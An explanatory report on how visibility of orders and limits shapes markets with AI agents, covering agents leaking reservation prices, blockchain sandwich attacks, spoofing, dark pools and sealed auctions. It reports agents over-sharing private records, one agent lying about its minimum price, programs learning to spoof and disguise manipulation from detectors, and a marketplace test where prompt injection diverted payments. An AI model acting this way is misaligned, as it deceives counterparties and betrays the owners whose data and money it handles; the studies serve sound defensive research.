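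Sellers that can't see how much customers are willing to pay have to learn it from sales, which is hard. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had language models sell to 24 simulated customers through repeated sealed offers. Even the most profitable model earned less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have made. Some of the shortfall came from losing sales to rivals, and some from charging customers less than they would have accepted.

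### How agents give their limits away

An agent usually needs to know its owner's limit to bargain well, but an agent that knows the limit can reveal it by mistake. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent tries to sell a used Honda listed at $15,000. The owner's instructions set a minimum of $12,000 and forbid the agent to mention it. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take, and an honest answer could cost the owner $3,000.

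An agent that never states its limit can still reveal it through its offers. Suppose it offers $2,000, then $2,500, then $2,750. Each increase is half the one before, so the other side can work out that the offers are heading for $3,000. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) considers a customer with a $3,000 budget for health insurance. The customer's agent uses cryptography to stop the insurer from reading the budget directly, but this doesn't hide the pattern of offers.

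The proposed remedy is to add randomness, so that agents with similar budgets make similar offers. It uses a standard called differential privacy, which requires

*P(A | B) ≤ e^ε · P(A | B′) + δ*

for any two neighbouring budgets *B* and *B′* and any set *A* of possible offer sequences. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no sequence can be more than about 11% likelier under one budget than under the other. In tests, randomised offers made an observer's guesses about the budget 43–50% less accurate, and 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded. The guarantee is strongest for budgets that are close together, so an insurer might still be able to tell a $3,000 customer from a $6,000 one.

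Agents may also reveal too much when they are trying to help a colleague. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,488 conversations in which one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive records. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needed the total payroll for a budget, while the other agent held every employee's name, salary and address. The researchers gave the record-keeping agent a trust score and counted how often it revealed more than the task required:

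| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this rise comes from the experiment's design. The trust score also controlled how strictly the agent guarded its records and how much detail it gave, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of trust. Xu and colleagues also report the other half of their paradox, that greater trust helped agents complete their tasks. But the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-exposure rates, so this evidence is weak.

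Splitting the sensitive records among several agents cut Llama-3-8B's over-exposure at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%, because the agents exchanged more messages and the researchers counted some of the extra data as exposure. Urgent or unexpected requests drew out more information than obvious impersonation (41% versus 20% on average), so an agent that screens only for hostile requests would miss much of the over-exposure.

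### Buying ahead of a visible order

A pending order reveals what an agent is about to do, so another agent may be able to act first. Traders call this front-running, and it is much older than AI agents. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) reports that in 2004 the major dealers on the New York Stock Exchange paid more than $240 million in fines for trading ahead of their customers' orders.

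Public blockchains have made front-running easier to carry out and to measure. A blockchain is a shared record maintained by many computers. On Ethereum, one of the largest, an order sent in the usual way waits in a public pool until a computer adds it to the record. Anyone can read the waiting orders and pay to have their own trade placed ahead of them.

Many of these trades use an automated exchange that holds a stock of two assets and sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose it holds $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, and a trader submits an order to spend $100,000 on tokens. Ignoring fees, the trader should receive 90,909 tokens. An attacker that sees the order can buy first and sell straight afterwards:

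| Step | Dollars held | Tokens held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker spends $50,000 | 1,050,000 | 952,381 | Attacker gets 47,619 tokens |
| Trader spends $100,000 | 1,150,000 | 869,565 | Trader gets 82,816 tokens |
| Attacker sells its tokens | 1,090,293 | 917,184 | Attacker gets $59,707 |

The attacker makes $9,707 and the trader gets about 9% fewer tokens. This is called a sandwich attack because the attacker trades before and after the victim. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) shows that for small trades, the best first purchase is about half the size of the victim's order. It also describes a trader who tried to exchange 220,000 units of one dollar-linked currency for another in March 2025 and received about 5,000.

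Traders can limit the damage by stating the fewest tokens they will accept. If the trader above insists on 90,000, the attacker can spend only about $5,300 before the order fails, and its profit falls to about $1,100. But the stated minimum works like a visible reservation price, because the attacker can raise the price until the trader gets only that minimum. A higher minimum reduces the attacker's profit but makes the order more likely to fail when other trading moves the price.

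Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, counted 1.79 million sandwich attacks on Ethereum's public pool between July 2023 and June 2026. Just 195 automated traders carried them out, and 98.9% of the attacks made a profit before fees, typically about $10. Other traders have responded by moving their trades out of public view, and the public pool's share of exchange trades fell from 60% to below 20% over the same period.

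Estimates of victims' losses need more care. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a 2026 post on the forum of Flashbots, which runs a private route for Ethereum orders, examined one month of figures from a popular tracking site. Three trades in obscure tokens made up 78% of all reported losses. In one, a person who spent $1.44 appeared to have lost $1.79 million. Correcting the three reduced the average loss per attacked trade from about $98 to $22.

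Private routes seem to protect traders. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) reports 123,030 victims among publicly visible orders and 3,126 among private ones in November and December 2024, although most exchange trades were already private. These counts imply that attackers hit about one public trade in 30 and one private trade in 2,800. The gap may partly reflect who uses private routes, since professional traders are probably harder to exploit. Gogol and colleagues also found almost no profitable attacks on several newer networks that keep pending orders private. An attacker there has to guess when to trade, and its two trades land on either side of the victim's only an estimated 5–20% of the time.

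A private order is still visible to whoever handles it. The Solana network has no public pool and sends orders straight to the computers that will process them next. Heimbach and colleagues nevertheless found 28 million sandwich attacks there, which earned the attackers about $345 million after fees. The pattern of attacks suggested that some of the processing computers leaked orders in the earlier part of the period, and that from 2025 the leaks came mainly from trading apps. Dark pools and encrypted orders are two attempts to let fewer parties see an order.

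Hiding orders doesn't help a trader whose next order is easy to guess. Some attackers on the Base network didn't need to see their victims' pending trades because the victims behaved so predictably. A bicycle maker that orders 10,000 brakes on the first Monday of every month has the same weakness.

### Planting false information

An agent that knows what others are watching can also show them something false. Suppose the brake platform displays every open order. A supplier's partner posts orders to buy 50,000 brakes at $44, intending to cancel them. Makers' agents mistake these orders for real demand and raise their bids to $45. The supplier sells to them, and the partner withdraws its orders. In financial markets this tactic is called spoofing, and the list of open orders is called the order book.

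Spoofing harms traders that read the order book. In Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, some simulated traders used the order book to predict prices and others ignored it, and only the first kind could be misled directly. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated 1,160 days of trading with 1,010 ordinary traders, ten of which read the order book to predict short-term price changes. Spoofing hurt those ten, and larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit.

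These studies came before trading agents built on language models, but they showed that a learning program could discover how to manipulate a market without being told to. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) worked out the market conditions under which a profit-seeking program would learn to spoof, and found such conditions on Nasdaq.

An overseer who can see a spoofer's orders may still fail to recognize them as manipulation. In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) tested how well a manipulator could disguise itself. They used one program designed to alter a manipulator's orders while preserving their effect on prices, and another designed to distinguish the altered orders from normal trading. The altered orders came to resemble those of a market maker, a trader that routinely offers to both buy and sell. A detector trained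 only on known tricks could therefore miss a manipulator that had adapted to it, though Wang and Wellman suggest using the disguised orders to train better detectors.

A manipulator can also make real trades to distort a published price. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied traders with a stake in a benchmark, a published figure calculated from market prices. Some of the manipulative strategies came from deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The manipulator earned less from its trades, but its gains from the benchmark more than made up the difference, at the expense of the market and of anyone with the opposite stake. A supplier could manipulate the brake platform's weekly average in the same way. If it had a separate contract to sell 100,000 brakes at the average price, raising that average by ten cents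 would earn it $10,000, so it could afford to overpay for a few crates.

One defence against spoofing is to hide part of the order book. In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018) designed spoofers that probed for the hidden part, and found that the effort and risk of probing outweighed the spoofers' gains.

Language-model agents can be manipulated more crudely, through the text that other agents write to them. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, asked them questions and placed orders. Some businesses used fake awards, fake reviews, warnings about rivals, or prompt injection, which is text designed to override the reader's instructions. Prompt injection diverted every payment to the manipulative business when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b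 or Qwen3-4b. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable only to the most aggressive injections.

These are mostly 2025 models, and the differences between them suggest that the weakness is not inevitable. When acting for customers, nearly all of them also usually accepted the first offer they received, and GPT-4o did so every time. A business that noticed this could win orders by replying quickly instead of offering a better price.

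### When seeing is harmless, and whom secrecy protects

Seeing another agent's limit is useful only to an agent that can act on it. If three suppliers can make brakes for $40 and all see that a buyer would pay $60, a supplier that quotes $59.99 will lose the order to one that quotes $55. Unless the suppliers collude, competition can push the price down towards $40 even though they can all see the buyer's limit. A supplier that must charge every customer the same posted price also gains little from seeing one customer's limit.

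Pending orders on the Tron network are public, but the network processes them in order of arrival, so attackers can't pay to have their order processed first. Heimbach and colleagues found 38,567 sandwich attacks there in three years, a small fraction of the number in Ethereum's public pool. The networks differ in other ways, such as trading volume, and some attackers on Tron still got ahead by being faster. But the comparison suggests that a designer can sometimes leave information visible and restrict what agents may do with it.

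Secrecy also makes it easier for agents to deceive each other. In the bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a language model rated how honestly agents spoke about their own limits, on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means complete openness. Agents that knew both limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when the other side was uninformed. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one, a lie that could work only because the buyer couldn't see the real figure.

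The people and programs that handle hidden orders can exploit them in a similar way. Mancino and Rezzoli traced about 65% of the attacks on private Ethereum orders to a single automated trader, and suggest that someone inside the private routes may have been leaking orders to it or colluding with it. A trader that uses such a route can't see who else has read its order. The researchers could detect the pattern only because Ethereum publishes every trade once it is complete, when it is too late for an attacker to trade ahead of it.

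## Evidence from dark pools and lit stock markets

Like the Ethereum traders who moved their orders out of public view, large stock investors have hidden theirs for decades. Dark pools began in the 1970s as private telephone networks between investors, according to Ye's *Understanding the Impacts of Dark Pools on Price Discovery* (2016). In 2025 they handled 17.74% of US share trading, according to *Let There Be Light*, a report by the stockbroker Rosenblatt. Economists have compared dark pools with lit exchanges in several countries, so stock markets offer unusually detailed evidence on what happens when traders hide their plans from one another.

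### How each venue matches an order

A lit exchange displays the orders waiting to trade. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $19.98 (the bid) and the lowest offer to sell one is $20.02 (the ask). The four-cent gap is the spread. An investor can buy immediately at $20.02, or post a bid of $19.99 that everyone can see and wait for a seller. The exchange fills the best-priced orders first and, at any one price, the oldest first.

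The classic dark pool matches buyers with sellers at the midpoint of the exchange's bid and ask prices, here $20.00, so each side saves two cents a share. Only the sender and the pool's operator know about a waiting order. If buyers want 700 shares and sellers offer 500, the pool fills 500 of the buy orders at random and returns the other 200. Unfilled orders are common. Ye cites studies in which only about 2–4% of dark orders traded, compared with 26–31% on exchanges.

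Zhu (2014), in *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?*, describes other kinds of dark pool. Some keep a hidden order book with prices between the exchange's bid and ask. In others, a trading program accepts or rejects each order at high speed.

A pension fund that wants to buy 500,000 shares has a good reason to hide its order, even at the risk of not trading. If it displays the whole order, sellers can raise their prices and other traders can buy first, as in the front-running on Ethereum. If this raises the fund's average price by ten cents, it pays $50,000 more.

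The fund may know nothing special about the company and just have new contributions to invest. But other traders have private information about what a share will soon be worth, and whoever trades with them will probably lose. Economists call this risk adverse selection. A dark pool's effect on prices depends largely on whether these informed traders use it.

### Why informed traders may prefer the exchange

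In Zhu's model, a share's price will soon rise or fall by the same amount, with equal probability, and only informed traders know which. Uninformed traders buy or sell for other reasons, such as needing cash.

Suppose 50 uninformed buyers, 50 uninformed sellers and 20 informed traders each send an order for one share to the pool. If the price is about to rise, all 20 informed traders buy. There are then 70 buyers for 50 shares, so each buy order has a 50/70 chance of trading, or 71%. If the price is about to fall, the informed traders sell instead, and every buy order trades. The chances are:

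| Trader | Price about to rise | Price about to fall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Uninformed buyer | 71% | 100% | 86% |
| Uninformed seller | 100% | 71% | 86% |

Informed traders all know the same thing, so they are always on the crowded side of a dark pool, while uninformed traders are on that side only half the time. However, an uninformed buyer is most likely to get a share when its price is about to fall, so the pool doesn't remove adverse selection.

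Let *σ* be the coming change in price, *S* the cost of trading on the exchange instead of at the midpoint, and *r* an informed trader's chance of trading in the pool. An informed trader earns *σ − S* on the exchange and *rσ* on average in the pool, so it prefers the exchange if

*S < (1 − r)σ*

If the price will move by $1 and *r* is 71%, an informed trader earns more on the exchange as long as *S* is less than 29 cents. If *S* is 25 cents, it chooses the exchange, where it earns 75 cents instead of the pool's 71. An uninformed buyer that would lose 30 cents by having to wait pays 25 cents on the exchange. In the pool, it loses about 19 cents on average, of which about 4 cents comes from delay and the rest from adverse selection, so it chooses the pool.

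This sorting makes trading on the exchange more expensive. The exchange's market maker loses money to informed traders and has to recover it from uninformed traders. With 10 informed and 100 uninformed traders, the market maker breaks even if *S* is 10/110 of the price change, or 9 cents. If half the uninformed traders move to the pool, *S* has to rise to 10/60, or 17 cents.

But the sorting can also make exchange prices more accurate. Uninformed buy and sell orders rarely balance, and the random surplus on one side obscures the informed traders' orders. When half the uninformed traders leave, the surplus is typically half as large, so the same ten informed orders are twice as large relative to it. In one of Zhu's numerical examples, adding a dark pool cut the typical pricing error from 7.1% to 2.6% of the price change.

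Zhu finds that dark pools don't always help. An unusually large surplus of uninformed orders can still mislead the market maker, and the pool makes the resulting error larger. The benefit also shrinks when private information stays private for longer. In volatile markets, the exchange's spread can become so wide that some informed traders join the pool, which drives uninformed traders out.

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to test the last prediction. Ibikunle and Rzayev, whose study is described in an Economics Observatory overview, found that dark pools lost business to exchanges when prices became highly volatile. Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, fell less for shares that could trade in dark pools than for similar shares that could trade only on exchanges. But the prices of the shares that could trade in dark pools became less efficient.

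### When informed traders hide

Zhu's informed traders know exactly what will happen, while Ye's can be wrong. In Ye's model, a trader with strong evidence goes to the exchange because it wants to be sure of trading. One with moderate evidence prefers the pool, where a better price reduces its loss if it is wrong. One with weak evidence doesn't trade.

The effect of a dark pool then depends on how good the traders' information is. If most informed traders have strong evidence, they stay on the exchange and the pool makes prices more accurate, as in Zhu's model. If most have only moderate evidence, they move to the pool and exchange prices become less accurate. Ye expects the second result to be more common for small or young firms, firms that spend heavily on research, and firms that few analysts follow.

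Zhu's argument also assumes that many informed traders compete. A trader who alone has some information has no informed rivals to crowd out its dark orders or force it to trade quickly. *Strategic Informed Trading and Dark Pools* (Ye and Zhu, 2018; not the Ye and Zhu cited above) studies this case using activist investors, who buy a large stake in a company and then press it to change. They know about their own campaign before the market does, and US rules later require them to disclose their recent trades. When the value of an activist's information was one standard deviation higher, dark pools' market share rose by 5.8% and price discovery fell by 9.7%.

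The two theories may therefore apply to different kinds of information. Traders racing to use the same earnings news have reason to pay for certain execution on the exchange, while an activist can wait. Even uninformed investors may not gain much from hiding their orders. In a model by Iyer, Johari and Moallemi, dark orders still face adverse selection, and trading on the exchange becomes more expensive. Under some reasonable assumptions, traders as a whole are worse off with the pool.

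A pool can reduce these problems by controlling who joins. *Differential access to dark markets and execution outcomes* (Brugler and Comerton-Forde, 2025) compared pools that do and don't restrict high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second. Trades in the more restrictive pools leaked less information and carried less risk of adverse selection. Hiding orders from the public seems to protect investors better when the operator also keeps out the traders most able to exploit them.

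### How much dark trading is too much

*Dark trading and price discovery*, by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, tests these theories on the 500 largest shares on the Australian Securities Exchange from February 2008 to October 2011. This was Australia's only stock exchange at the time, and brokers had to report every trade to it immediately, so one set of records covers all lit and dark trades, timed to the millisecond.

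The study separated ordinary dark trades from block trades, which are large deals that brokers negotiate privately. A block had to be worth at least A$1 million, or be part of a group of trades worth at least A$5 million, and could trade at any price. Other dark trades could be any size, but their prices had to be at or between the exchange's bid and ask. The two types together made up about 18% of the value traded.

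To find out where informed traders went, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated how much A$10,000 of buying or selling had moved the exchange price 60 seconds later. A lasting change suggests that the trader knew something. The results, in hundredths of a percent, were:

| Type of trade | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | 3.62 | 1.91 |
| Dark | 3.31 | 0.03 |
| Block | 0.15 | 0.01 |

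A typical dark trade thus carried almost no private information, as Zhu's model predicts. But the average was nearly as high as for lit trades, so a few dark trades must have carried a lot. Those could include trades by the kind of trader that Ye and Zhu studied.

When dark trading rose from 10% to 12.5% of the value traded in a share, the share's spread on the exchange widened by 2.2% to 7.2%, depending on the statistical method. This is also consistent with uninformed traders leaving the exchange.

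The researchers then measured price efficiency in three ways. If prices already reflect what traders know, past price changes shouldn't help predict the next one. The researchers therefore tested whether a share's recent returns predicted its later returns, and whether its price swings grew with time at the rate expected of unpredictable changes. They also tested whether earlier movements of the whole market predicted a share's return, which would mean that its price was slow to absorb news.

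Low levels of dark trading did no harm and may have helped. When dark trading exceeded about 10% of a stock's traded value on a given day, prices were less efficient than they would have been with no dark trading. An increase from 10% to 20% worsened measures of price efficiency by 10% to 26% of a standard deviation.

Dark trading might have increased because prices were already inefficient. To rule this out, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš used rule changes that affected dark trading for other reasons. Until November 2009, for example, a broker had to display an order on the exchange for ten seconds before trading it in the dark. They also predicted each share's dark trading from the level in other shares of similar size. Both methods confirmed the harm and generally produced larger estimates than the simpler analysis. The measures partly reflect how hard a share is to trade, but the harm remained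 when the researchers recalculated them over months instead of within days.

Block trades had a different effect. Prices were most efficient when blocks made up about 15% of the value traded, and remained more efficient than with no blocks until the share reached about 40%. One reason is that brokers can find large investors who would trade at the right price but haven't posted an order anywhere. Many of these deals wouldn't happen without private negotiation, whereas most ordinary dark trades would move to the exchange. A broker can also assure the buyer that the seller needs cash and has no secret bad news. The buyer therefore knows more about a block than about an anonymous order on the exchange, even though the public knows less.

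The harm above 10% seems to contradict Zhu, who found that moving uninformed traders off the exchange makes prices more accurate. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš suggest that the results differ because of what informed traders know. In Zhu's model they all know the same fact, so prices lose little accuracy if some of them stop doing research. But if each analyst finds different information, accurate prices depend on research by many analysts. Analysts profit from their research by trading with uninformed investors, so they have less reason to do it when those investors move to dark pools.

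British shares show a similar pattern with different limits. *City goes dark* (Ibikunle, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021) examined lit and dark trading together, using a sample of 288 large shares, according to the Economics Observatory. Moderate dark trading reduced adverse selection across the whole market, even though it reduced liquidity on the exchange. On average, the benefit disappeared when dark trading reached about 14% of the value traded, but the limit was about 9% for the most heavily traded shares and up to 25% for the least traded. Trading in many of the less traded shares already relied on private deals with brokers, which may be why their limit was higher.

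None of these limits is a safe level for a whole market. The Australian limit applies to one share on one day, and heavily traded shares tend to have more dark trading, which pushes up the market-wide figure. From January to October 2011, only 62 of 498 Australian shares had dark trading above 10% on most days. The US figure of 17.74% therefore doesn't show that a typical US share has passed a harmful level.

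Regulators may also not know how much trading is dark, and without a reliable count they can't enforce a limit on it. *Aggregate market quality implications of dark trading* (Aquilina, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by the same four researchers as the British study, concluded that dark trading didn't appear harmful at the levels of the time. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator that published the paper, has since concluded that dark trading in London may be up to three times the official figure, as Holloway reported in *London Dark Trading Volumes Dwarf Official Figures, FCA Finds* (2026). The official figure missed private trades that went through banks and other venues but took their prices from the London Stock Exchange.

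### What happened when regulators capped dark pools

In 2018 the European Union began to limit midpoint trading in each share. Regulators suspended it if, over 12 months, one dark venue handled more than 4% of all trading in the share or dark venues together handled more than 8%. The suspensions let researchers compare shares that lost access to dark pools with shares that kept it.

*Dark matters*, by Ibikunle, Li and colleagues, found that the suspended shares became harder to trade than the others and that their prices tended to become less efficient. The 8% limit was below the levels at which the Australian and British studies found harm, so it may have stopped dark trading that was still useful.

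Evidence from the Toronto Stock Exchange seems to point the other way. The exchange introduced hidden orders in stages, and most of these orders traded at the midpoint. Foley, Malinova and Park (2013), cited by Zhu, compared shares before and after the change and found that it widened spreads on the exchange. However, wider spreads don't necessarily mean higher costs overall, because some investors pay less by trading at the midpoint. Removing a venue also differs from adding one, since investors who lose access to a dark pool may move to another private venue instead of returning to the exchange.

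Regulators in Canada (from 2012) and Australia (from 2013) instead required small dark trades to offer a meaningfully better price than the exchange. This limits dark trading without banning it, because investors can hide small trades only when they also get a better price.

The EU has since simplified its rule. The Council of the European Union describes a single cap of 7%, measured across all EU venues over 12 months. The cap covers only trades under the reference price waiver, an exemption that lets a venue match hidden orders at a price taken from another market. Large orders can qualify for a separate exemption. If a share exceeds the cap, venues must stop using the waiver for that share for three months, according to *Publication Of The First Single Volume Cap Data* (2025), a notice from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. ESMA published the first results on 9 October 2025.

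The number of suspended shares and similar products fell by 39% between October and December 2025, according to The TRADE's *Europe increasingly becoming a patchwork of auctions and off-exchange trading, finds report*. But Global Trading's *ESMA transparency changes set to backfire, SIs say* reports that the new cap pushes hidden orders into periodic auctions, which collect orders briefly and then match them. Lit order books accounted for only 27% of the trading open to investors generally in the last quarter of 2025. A cap on one kind of hidden trading may therefore do little to increase the number of displayed orders, and Britain has removed its cap.

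The United States has no such cap. According to Rosenblatt, 50.61% of share trading took place off exchanges in 2025. Virtu (2026), a trading firm, put the figure at 48.9% in April 2026, up from 46.5% in March. Dark pools accounted for only about a third of off-exchange trading in 2025. Much of the rest came from wholesalers, firms that fill small investors' orders themselves. Rosenblatt also found that the share of trading in large blocks at dark pools and similar venues fell to a record low. US dark pools have thus moved away from large block trades, the kind that did no harm in Australia.

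Rule 611 connects these hidden trades to the exchanges by forbidding a venue from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. In June 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish the rule (*SEC Moves Towards Tokenized Field of Dreams*, Markets Media, 2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, thinks it encouraged too many new venues and split trading among them. Without it, investors would depend more on their brokers to find the best price.

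### Showing orders before a trade and reporting it afterwards

Dark pools hide orders but don't normally hide completed trades. Publishing orders before a trade (pre-trade transparency) can have very different effects from publishing prices and volumes afterward (post-trade transparency).

Experiments with pre-trade transparency have had opposite results. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš cite a study of the New York Stock Exchange, which began publishing waiting orders through its OpenBook service. The results supported a theory that more openness improves liquidity and price discovery by helping other traders compete with the specialist, the exchange's official dealer in a share. But liquidity fell when the Toronto exchange took a similar step.

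The explanation offered for Toronto is that a displayed order gives everyone else a free option. Suppose an investor offers to sell at $20.02 and good news raises the share's value to $20.50. A fast trader can buy at the old price before the investor cancels the order. This is more likely when more people can see the order, so investors may post fewer orders. In New York, openness may have helped more because it reduced one dealer's advantage.

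Hiding orders that had been public can also do harm. When the electronic market Island stopped displaying its orders in three exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares, overall trading costs rose and price discovery worsened.

Post-trade reports can recover some of the information that dark orders hide. Zhu shows this by letting the market maker see the pool's volume as well as the exchange's. Suppose the exchange receives 70 buy orders and 50 sell orders. The market maker knows that 20 informed traders are all on one side and that uninformed buyers and sellers each split evenly between the exchange and the pool. There are two possibilities:

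| | Informed traders are buying | Informed traders are selling |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed buyers on the exchange | 50 | 70 |
| Uninformed sellers on the exchange | 50 | 30 |
| Trades in the pool | 50 | 30 |

If the pool reports 50 trades, the informed traders are buying, and if it reports 30, they are selling. In Zhu's model, the combined volumes almost always reveal what the informed traders know. Real traders divide less predictably, so a real report reveals less, but it can still be useful without identifying anyone.

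When Zhu wrote, US dark pools had to report trades within 90 seconds and reported more than 99% of them within 30. But Comerton-Forde and Putniņš point out that these reports don't show when the investor sent the order, its original size, or whether its price changed. If an order never trades, the public never learns about it. These omissions protect a fund that has bought 10,000 of the 500,000 shares it wants, because the report shows the purchase but not the 490,000 shares still to come.

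A report can also appear too soon. Suppose a dealer buys $10 million of a rarely traded bond from a pension fund and needs several days to resell it. If everyone learns of the purchase immediately, other traders know that the dealer is anxious to sell, so they can offer less. Expecting this, the dealer will pay the fund less or refuse the trade. Delaying the report, or leaving out the exact size of the trade, would partly protect the dealer. But delay also leaves other investors trading at outdated prices.

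### What carries over to AI agents

The brake platform could copy a dark pool by matching makers' and suppliers' agents without showing either side's orders to the other, but it would need a way to set prices. Most dark pools take their prices from an exchange, which works only while enough traders post orders publicly. The platform would have no midpoint to use if it hid every quote. If it hid most of them, a few visible quotes would set the price for many hidden deals, and a supplier could profit by distorting those few.

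Brakes are also harder to price than shares. One share in a company is the same as another, but brakes differ in quality, delivery date and warranty. A public price for a standard brake would help only with similar orders, so agents would have to negotiate prices for the others.

Prompt post-trade reports may do more harm on the platform than in a stock market. Shares have thousands of buyers and sellers, so a report seldom helps a few of them keep prices up. The platform has only four suppliers, which could use the reports to coordinate, as the Danish concrete firms seem to have done.

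Supervision matters more when agents can't watch the market for themselves. Zhu cites the dark pool Pipeline, which claimed to admit only investment firms but filled most of its customers' orders through its own trading affiliate. The SEC announced its findings against Pipeline in 2011, and in 2012 it charged another operator, eBX, with failing to protect customers' confidential information. A maker's agent in a hidden market couldn't check for such abuses, so someone independent would need access to the operator's full records.

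Zhu's sorting of informed and uninformed traders may not work the same way with AI agents. It depends on how much traders lose when an order fails, and an agent that can resubmit every few seconds may lose little. Agents could also send many tiny orders to find out whether a large one is waiting, a practice known as pinging, though a minimum order size would make this more expensive. Buyers' agents that run on the same model may react to the same news in the same way. They would then crowd onto one side of the pool, as informed traders do, and their orders would often fail together even if none of them had private information.

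The Australian and British limits of 9% to 25% can't be used to set how many brake orders a platform can safely hide, because they depend on how those markets work and how investors pay for research. The exception for block trades probably transfers better, since it doesn't depend on a particular percentage. A maker that needs 50,000 brakes may prefer to approach suppliers privately, and may not place the order if every supplier would know about it in advance. The platform could let agents negotiate such orders in private and report them later, while keeping enough routine orders visible to provide a reference price.

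## What sealed-bid auctions hide, and with what effect

Most dark pools take their prices from a market where traders can see orders. A sealed-bid auction can hide every bid and still produce its own price, because an auctioneer collects the bids and applies a fixed rule to them. Governments use these auctions to sell timber, and websites use them to sell advertising space in a fraction of a second.

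### Three ways to sell a crate of brakes

Suppose a supplier has one crate left of a discontinued brake, and agents for three bicycle makers want it. The supplier could use any of these formats:

| Format | What bidders see before the sale ends | What the winner pays |
|---|---|---|
| First-price sealed auction | Only their own bid | Its own bid |
| Second-price sealed auction | Only their own bid | The second-highest bid |
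| Open ascending auction | The rising price, and usually when rivals drop out | The price at which the last rival drops out |

When a maker buys and suppliers compete, the auction runs in reverse and the lowest quote wins, but the reasoning is the same.

An agent in a second-price auction should bid exactly what the crate is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose the crate is worth $60 to the agent. If the highest rival bid is $50, any bid above $50 wins the crate for $50, and a lower bid would forgo a $10 profit. If the highest rival bid is $70, the agent could win only by paying more than the crate is worth to it. In the open auction, the agent should stay in until the price reaches $60, for the same reason. In the second-price auction, though, the agent has to trust the auctioneer about the second-highest bid.

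In a first-price auction, an agent that bids its full value earns nothing even when it wins, so it has to bid less. How much less depends on what it expects from rivals it can't see. Suppose each maker's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, and both rivals bid two-thirds of their values. A bid of *b* beats one rival with probability 3*b*/200 and beats both with probability (3*b*/200)². An agent with value *v* therefore expects a profit of

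*(v − b)(3b/200)²*

This is largest when *2(v − b) = b*, so the agent should also bid two-thirds of its value. With *N* bidders, the fraction is (*N* − 1)/*N*, so bidders bid closer to their values when there are more of them.

The highest of the three values is $75 on average, so the average winning bid in the first-price auction is two-thirds of $75, or $50. The second-highest value is also $50 on average, so the supplier expects $50 in the other two formats as well. In a single sale, though, the formats can raise very different amounts. If the values are $90, $45 and $15, the first-price auction raises $60 and the other two raise $45. If the values are $84, $78 and $30, the first-price auction raises $56 and the other two raise $78.

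### When hiding bids makes no difference

This result is called revenue equivalence. William Vickrey described it in 1961, and Roger Myerson later proved a general version. It depends on several assumptions:

- Each bidder knows what the item is worth to it, and would not change its mind if it learned what others thought.
- The values are independent and come from the same distribution.
- Each bidder maximises its average profit and can afford to pay its bid.
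- The number of bidders is fixed, and they don't collude.
- The bidder with the highest value wins, and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no profit.

If all of these assumptions hold, a seller has no financial reason to prefer either open or sealed bids. Arguments for either format are mostly about which assumption fails.

The assumption about profit can fail when an AI agent is instructed to maximise something else. Agents that buy online advertising often aim for the best return on investment, meaning profit divided by the price paid. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) works out how such agents should bid. In a second-price auction they still bid their full value. In a first-price auction with three bidders and a minimum price of $5, an agent with a value of $60 bids about $31, compared with $40 for an agent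 that maximises profit. It bids less because winning at a low price improves its return enough to make up for losing more often. By the paper's formula, the seller's average revenue from three such agents is about $39 in the first-price auction, compared with about $50 in the second-price one. A seller therefore needs to know what the agents are trying to maximise before choosing a format.

### Why openness can raise prices

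Bidders often try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Suppose the discontinued brakes are worth $100 to any maker if they are sound and $20 if they are flawed, and both are equally likely. One agent has an inspection report and another does not. In a first-price sealed auction, the informed agent bids only $20 for flawed brakes. If the uninformed agent bids more than $20, it is certain to win flawed brakes but may lose sound ones. It has to bid cautiously, which lets the informed agent win sound brakes cheaply.

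In equilibrium, neither agent bids more than $60. The uninformed agent breaks even, the informed one earns $20 on average, and the supplier gets the other $40 of the crate's $60 average value. If the supplier publishes the report, both agents bid $100 for sound brakes and $20 for flawed ones. The supplier then gets $60 on average, even though the report is sometimes bad.

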